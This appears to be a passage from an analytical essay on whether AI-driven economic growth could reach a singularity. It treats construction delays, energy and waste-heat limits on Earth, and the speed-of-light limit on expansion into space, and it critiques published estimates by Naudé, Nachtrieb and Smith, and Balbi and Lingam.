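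The wage comparison is the less reliable of the two. By Binder's figures, a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour would earn back its cost in six weeks. This is a good measure of how profitable the first robots would be, but a poor one of how fast the economy could grow, because each robot's work would be worth less once robots were common, and the rest of the supply chain would still take about a year to double.

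### How delay slows growth

A factory contributes nothing while it is under construction. Let a be the amount of new capital that one unit of working capital can make in a year, and τ the number of years before new capital starts to work. In an economy growing steadily at rate g, capital was smaller by a factor of e^(−gτ) when the projects opening today began. The growth rate is therefore the solution of

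g = a · e^(−gτ)

If a is 1, so that capital can make its own value in new capital every year, the results are as follows.

| Delay before new capital works | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% a year | 0.7 years |
| 3 months | 82% | 0.8 years |
| 1 year | 57% | 1.2 years |
| 2 years | 43% | 1.6 years |
| 5 years | 27% | 2.6 years |
| 10 years | 17% | 4.0 years |

Delay has very little effect on growth in a slow economy. If a is 0.03, a five-year delay lowers growth only from 3 percent to 2.6 percent. But in a fast economy, delay can matter more than productivity. With a five-year delay, making capital ten times as productive raises growth only from 27 to 57 percent.

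Binder's calculation uses separate delays for equipment and buildings. When both are six months, growth falls from 79 to 58 percent, almost exactly what the simple formula gives. A six-month delay corresponds to about a year of construction, because builders install materials gradually, so on average the materials sit unused for about half the construction period. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. With a two-year delay for buildings and a six-month delay for equipment, growth would be 46 percent.

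### Why a minimum delay rules out a singularity

A fixed delay does more to hyperbolic growth than slow it down. Take an economy with excess returns ε of 1, in which capital grows according to dK/dt = K². If K starts at 1, it reaches infinity after exactly one year. Now suppose that investment takes a year to produce working capital:

dK/dt = K(t − 1)²

If K was 1 throughout the previous year, additions in the first year depend only on that constant value, so K rises steadily from 1 to 2. It reaches 4.3 after two years, 13 after three, 78 after four and about 1,600 after five. Growth keeps accelerating, but K remains finite at all times.

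The same reasoning works for any production function that gives finite output from finite inputs. All the capital that starts working during the next τ years comes from investment already made. That investment was finite, so K is still finite at the end of those years, and the argument then applies to the next τ years. Output also stays finite in Roodman's example, where it rises from 4 to 36 in one generation, because adding another generation never makes it infinite.

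Delays in physical investment are enough to prevent a finite-time singularity, even if research has no delay, provided that research returns φ are zero or negative. Technology can then grow at most exponentially over any period in which K is finite, as in the earlier case of research without physical expansion. If φ is above zero, research without delay could still drive technology to infinity in finite time. Forethought similarly notes that a company can run millions of copies of a new AI as soon as it finishes training, whereas producing millions of robots would take years.

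To rule out a singularity, the delay must also have a minimum length. If each round of construction took half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds would fit into a finite time and a singularity would again be possible. In computing, lead times have lengthened as projects have grown. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, developers of small AI models could rent chips with almost no wait, while further scaling requires new data centres and chip plants that take several years to build.

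Even Binder's most advanced solar design has short minimum delays. Copper refining takes about a week, because a higher current would spoil the metal deposit, and a solar field finished at sunset produces nothing until morning. Delays of a few days would rule out a literal singularity but still allow extremely fast growth, so they matter more to the mathematics than to a forecast for the next decade.

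### Mines and power stations

Longer delays could slow resource gathering in practice. According to figures in the Forethought discussion, a mine takes more than 14 years to open, and most of that time is spent on exploration and feasibility work. Binder's main calculation uses the same six-month delay for a mine as for any other structure and includes no separate time for finding the ore.

Exploration costs much less than construction, but spending early in a fast-growing economy means forgoing large returns. Suppose that 1 percent of a mine's cost goes into exploration 14 years before it opens. At 59 percent growth, the same resources invested elsewhere would have grown about 3,900-fold by the opening, to 39 times the mine's entire cost. If exploration began only two years before opening, they would have grown to about 3 percent of that cost. A takeoff would therefore depend on deposits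 that people had already mapped, or on much faster exploration.

Automation could cut some of this time considerably. Drilling crews could work day and night and survey many sites at once, and software could interpret the samples immediately. More factories making drills, turbines and transformers would shorten the queues for equipment. A large transformer takes about three months to make, but customers can wait years for delivery.

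Some steps have to happen in order. Surveyors choose where to drill next partly from what the last holes contained, and concrete has to harden before it can carry a load. Such delays especially affect large nuclear plants, which is one reason Binder prefers solar power for a rapidly growing economy. Solar farms consist of many small, identical units, each of which can start producing electricity while workers install the rest.

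## Where do physical limits stop the growth, and what does the singularity then mean?

An economy cannot collect more sunlight than reaches it, however quickly it builds solar farms. Low gathering returns θ and long construction delays slow an economy's gathering of resources, but more machines or better technology can ease both. The natural endowment limits the total it can gather. Once the economy uses all of that endowment, θ is zero and extra labour and capital gather no more resources.

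An economy may get little warning of such a limit, so a long record of successful gathering is weak evidence that the limit is far away. If builders cover empty desert with solar panels, twice as many panels give twice as much power until the desert is full. An economy that uses 1 percent of the available sunlight is less than seven doublings from using all of it, and θ could stay close to 1 for almost all of that expansion.

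### Energy and the number of robots

Davidson and Hadshar expect energy to limit the robot population before raw materials do. Builders can make robots from common elements and reuse the materials, but energy turns into heat once a machine has used it. About 2×10^17 watts of sunlight reach the Earth, and a human body runs on roughly 100 watts. If robots were as efficient as human bodies and used 5 percent of the sunlight, their number could reach

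0.05 × 2×10^17 / 100 = 10^14

That is 100 trillion robots, or about 12,000 for each person alive. Manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots when Davidson and Hadshar wrote, so the number could grow a billionfold, which takes 30 doublings.

The economy as a whole has much less room to grow than the robot population. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) puts world energy use at 633 exajoules a year, or an average of 2×10^13 watts. The sunlight reaching Earth is 10,000 times that. Davidson and Hadshar put the room for growth in energy use at 3 to 4 orders of magnitude, or 10 to 13 doublings, so the top of their range would take all the sunlight. The 5 percent of sunlight in their robot calculation is 500 times present energy use, or nine doublings. The robot population can double more times than that because its first 21 doublings would only bring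 its energy use up to what people use now.

This difference affects how fast growth could become. Davidson and Hadshar's central learning rate halves the doubling time every three doublings, and their cautious rate halves it every five. Over 30 doublings, the doubling time would fall from a year to a few hours at the central rate, or to a few days at the cautious one. But robots also need mines, factories and power stations. If the doubling time depends on the size of the whole economy, which has nine doublings left, it would fall only to about six weeks at the central rate, or three and a half months at the cautious one.

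The 100-watt figure also covers only the robot itself. Today's economy uses about 2,400 watts per person. If each robot needed that much, including its share of the mines and factories, the same energy would support about 4 trillion robots instead of 100 trillion.

Raw materials could still run short before energy does. If each robot contained a kilogram of copper, 10^14 robots would need 100 billion tonnes. That is about 100 times today's reserves and more than 4,000 years of mine production at the present rate, but less than 0.01 percent of the copper in the Earth's crust. Energy is the first limit only if miners can extract metals from very low-grade rock at a bearable cost or engineers can do without the scarce ones. Davidson and Hadshar make their claim about mature technology, for which it is reasonable to assume that one of these conditions holds.

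### Waste heat

Fusion could supply far more energy than an economy on Earth could safely use. Fusion reactors could burn deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that the deuterium in seawater holds 15.8 trillion exajoules. The 100 trillion robots would use 10^16 watts, and at that rate the deuterium would last 50 million years.

The difficulty is that almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. The Earth loses heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to be warmer to radiate more. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, derive the warming from this balance. With their values for sunlight and for the share of it that the Earth reflects, their equation becomes

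warming = 288 × [(1 + Q/238)^(1/4) − 1]

Here 288 is the Earth's average temperature in kelvins (15°C), 238 is the sunlight the Earth absorbs in watts per square metre, and Q is the extra heat in the same units. The fourth root appears because the heat the Earth radiates increases with the fourth power of its temperature. Q is now about 0.04, compared with 2.7 for the warming effect of greenhouse gases. The next table applies the equation to larger amounts of heat.

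| Warming from waste heat | Likely effect | Energy use compared with today | Doublings from today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6°C | Possible worldwide collapse of biodiversity | 520 times | 9.0 |
| 12°C | Large regions too hot for people and most other mammals | 1,070 times | 10.1 |
| 42°C | The Earth starts to lose its water | 4,400 times | 12.1 |
| 85°C | The average surface temperature reaches boiling point | 11,000 times | 13.4 |

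Balbi and Lingam take the danger thresholds in the first three rows from earlier research. Energy use would reach the first threshold in about 210 years at 3 percent growth, 21 years at 30 percent, and nine years if it doubled every year.

Solar power causes less warming because most sunlight turns into heat anyway. Panels add heat only by absorbing the roughly 30 percent of sunlight that the Earth would otherwise reflect. The advantage depends on how efficient the equipment is, as the following ways of delivering 10^16 watts show.

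| Source of 10^16 watts | Extra heat, in watts | Warming |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion, with all the heat put to use | 1.0×10^16 | 6°C |
| Fusion plants that turn a third of their heat into electricity | 3.0×10^16 | 16°C |
| Black solar panels with perfect efficiency | 0.3×10^16 | 2°C |
| Black solar panels with 25 percent efficiency | 1.2×10^16 | 7°C |

The panels in the last row would cover about 118 million square kilometres, more than all the habitable land. Perfect panels over the entire planet would warm it by 27°C.

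Mirrors could reflect sunlight back into space, allowing more waste heat to be released without warming the Earth. But even if they blocked all sunlight, the Earth at its present temperature could shed only 1.2×10^17 watts, about 6,000 times present energy use. Better energy efficiency would raise the output this energy could support, but not the rate at which the Earth can lose heat.

Balbi and Lingam themselves put the ceiling much lower, at about 0.85 to 0.9 on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by energy use. A civilisation at 0.9 uses 10^15 watts. Their equation gives only 0.6°C of warming at that level, so the published ceiling appears to be too low by at least a factor of ten.

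Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that the Earth would reach boiling point in 67 years if energy use grew by 15 percent a year. They take that rate from the recent growth of AI's electricity use and apply it to all the energy people use. AI consumed only 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024. If AI's electricity use alone grew that fast, the Earth would take at least 95 years to reach boiling point. Their simulation also has fusion expanding until the deuterium runs out in 2200, more than a century after their own heat limit.

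### A predicted collapse after superintelligence

The economist Wim Naudé uses the same physics to predict how soon advanced AI could end civilisation. Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, supposes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, raises economic growth to 35 percent a year. Energy use grows 0.9 times as fast, starting from 18 trillion watts. Bringing the oceans to boiling point takes about 220,000 trillion watts of extra heat, so the time available is

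ln(220,165/18) / (0.35 × 0.9) = 9.41/0.315 ≈ 30 years

Naudé's abstract gives 26 years instead, because the paper works out 0.35 × 0.9 as 0.35.

The factor of 0.9 has a weak basis. Naudé calls it a correlation, which measures how consistently two quantities move together, not how much one grows when the other does. If energy use grew only half as fast as output, the oceans would take 54 years to boil.

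The source of the energy is a bigger problem. The heat required to boil the oceans exceeds all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so solar panels on the ground could never supply it. At Naudé's growth rate, the coal, oil, gas and uranium that Nachtrieb and Smith list would run out in year 19. Fusion, which does not yet supply any commercial power, would then have to provide nearly all the energy and keep expanding by more than 30 percent a year.

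People would also have to keep building while the planet heated up. Waste heat alone would cause 1°C of warming by year 14 and 6°C by year 20. Naudé accepts that the Earth would become too hot for people long before the oceans boiled. But an economy that had grown more than a thousandfold by year 20 could respond, for example by shutting down power stations or moving them off the planet.

The calculation shows that energy use on Earth cannot grow this fast for more than about three decades. It leaves out any response to the heat, so it doesn't establish that growth ends in collapse.

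### Expansion into space

Carl Shulman, a researcher interviewed in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, considers waste heat the hardest of Earth's limits to engineer around, and expects it to push economic activity off the planet. Computer chips could work in orbit and send their results back. The Sun's total output is about 19 trillion times present energy use, so energy use could double 44 times before reaching it.

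Growth beyond the Sun depends on how quickly a civilisation can spread. Suppose it expands in every direction at a constant speed v. After t years it fills a sphere with a volume of

V = (4/3) · π · (v·t)^3

The sphere's volume increases with the cube of time, so its growth rate is 3/t, which is 3 percent a year after a century and 0.3 percent a year after a millennium. A higher expansion speed makes the sphere larger at every date but leaves the growth rate unchanged. Even if gathering inside the sphere were perfect, the flow of resources could not keep growing faster than the sphere's volume.

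Nachtrieb and Smith turn this into a limit on distance. To sustain a growth rate g, the edge of a sphere with radius r must move outward at g·r/3. This reaches the speed of light, c, when

r = 3c/g

An economy growing 3 percent a year reaches this limit at 100 light-years. At 15 percent a year, it reaches the limit at 20 light-years, 33 years after the civilisation starts using the Sun's entire output. An economy that doubles every year reaches it at 4.3 light-years, roughly the distance to the nearest star, so yearly doubling would have to end at about the time the first ships arrived there, even if they travelled at the speed of light.

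Output could grow faster than the sphere if each unit of it needed less and less energy. But physics sets a minimum energy for some activities. At room temperature, erasing one bit of information takes at least 2.9×10^−21 joules, as Naudé points out. Computers still use far more than this. If every unit of output needs some minimum amount of energy, output too can eventually grow no faster than the cube of time.

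### What the growth equations leave out

A model that predicts infinite output must omit something that becomes important as output rises. Roodman names three omissions.

Real economies invest and invent in separate steps, while the equations treat both as continuous. Roodman thinks this approximation may be good enough when growth is 1 percent a year but perhaps not when it is 1 percent an hour. A simulation with finite steps never reaches infinity, and stops only when the numbers become too large for the computer to store. Adding construction delays to the model also prevents it from reaching infinity.

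The second omission is that people change how much they save and invest. In Roodman's equations the investment rates are constant, apart from a fixed adjustment for technology. This matters little if the economy is settling into steady growth, but it is less plausible if growth is accelerating and people can foresee it. The economy with full gathering and an ε of 0.25 starts out growing at 20 percent a year and investing 20 percent of its output in new labour and capital. Once K has grown a thousandfold, it could cut that share to 3.6 percent, reduce research spending in proportion, and still grow at 20 percent a year. People could consume the gains from better technology instead of using them to speed up growth.

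The third is thermodynamics. Economic activity depends on a limited flow of usable energy from the Sun and the Earth's interior, but most growth models let production continue without using anything up. In these models, even machines depreciate at the same rate whether they run all day or stand idle. The fixed natural resources in Roodman's main model slow growth but never cap it. Roodman notes that limited energy does not set an absolute cap in principle, since value depends on what people want and they might come to want things that need no energy, but considers this possibility academic.

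### Growth before the ceiling

Even if the economy never becomes infinite, most of the growth leading up to that point can still happen. The table shows how long three economies with full gathering take to reach various sizes. All three initially grow by 20 percent a year. The first has constant technology, while the other two do research and have an ε of 0.25. The last column gives the first full year in which an economy that reinvests only once a year has passed each size.

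| Size of K compared with the start | Years, constant technology | Years, with research | Years, with research and yearly reinvestment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 11.5 | 8.8 | 11 |
| 100 times | 23.0 | 13.7 | 17 |
| 1,000 times | 34.5 | 16.4 | 21 |
| 10,000 times | 46.1 | 18.0 | 24 |
| Infinite | never | 20 | never |

Under full gathering, energy use grows in proportion to K, so a limit of about 1,000 times present energy use stops all three economies at the same size. Only the middle one has a singularity, but whether an economy has one matters less than when it reaches the limit. The two economies with research reach it after 16 and 21 years, and the one with constant technology reaches it after 35.

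A real ceiling would probably slow growth gradually. This can be modelled by multiplying the growth rate of the economy with the singularity by (1 − K/1000), which falls to zero at the ceiling. The economy then takes 16.7 years to grow 500-fold, compared with 15.8 years without a ceiling. Its growth rate peaks at 60 percent a year, when K is 200 times its starting size, and then declines. The original model's timing for the first 500-fold expansion is therefore nearly right, although the singularity it predicts in year 20 does not happen.

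On the first omission, Roodman similarly concludes that output would still become enormous even if it never became infinite. A rapid takeoff depends mainly on whether the equations hold over the next nine or ten doublings. Depletion, poor substitutes and slow construction could each make them fail much earlier, and a distant ceiling is no evidence about whether they will.

### The singularity as a change of regime

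Johansen and Sornette regard singularities as mathematical idealisations that nature never reaches but which "foreshadow an important transition" in the system. Their example is a coin spinning on a table, which wobbles faster and faster as it settles. In the idealised equations it completes infinitely many rotations in a finite time, but air drag and friction stop a real coin.

In one model, the growth rate of a population p is proportional to C − p, where C is the carrying capacity, the population that the environment can support. Farming, fuel and new territory all raise C, so this is another form of the gathering feedback. If C rises fast enough as the population grows, the population becomes infinite at a finite date, but if C reaches a physical maximum, growth slows and stops. The singularity therefore comes from assuming that C can rise without limit.

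Johansen and Sornette interpret the slowdown in population growth after about 1970 as the start of the transition, because it came only 80 years before their fitted date of 2052, a short gap in a 2,000-year record. This makes their theory difficult to test, since both acceleration and slowing count as evidence for it. The slowdown also came from smaller families, not from a shortage of energy or land.

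The theory gives little guidance about what comes next. Johansen and Sornette's scenarios include a severe recession as the environment deteriorates, rich communities living behind fortifications, and a society that values knowledge more than material wealth. They also argue that more of the familiar kinds of innovation cannot prevent the transition, because they add to the acceleration. This is correct for a fixed limit on energy use, since faster growth in energy use reaches the limit sooner.

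But the fitted date of 2052 comes from past growth in population and wealth, not from any physical limit. The heat limit depends on the Earth's size and temperature. If energy use grew by 2 percent a year, waste heat would take about 310 years to warm the Earth by 6°C, long after that date.
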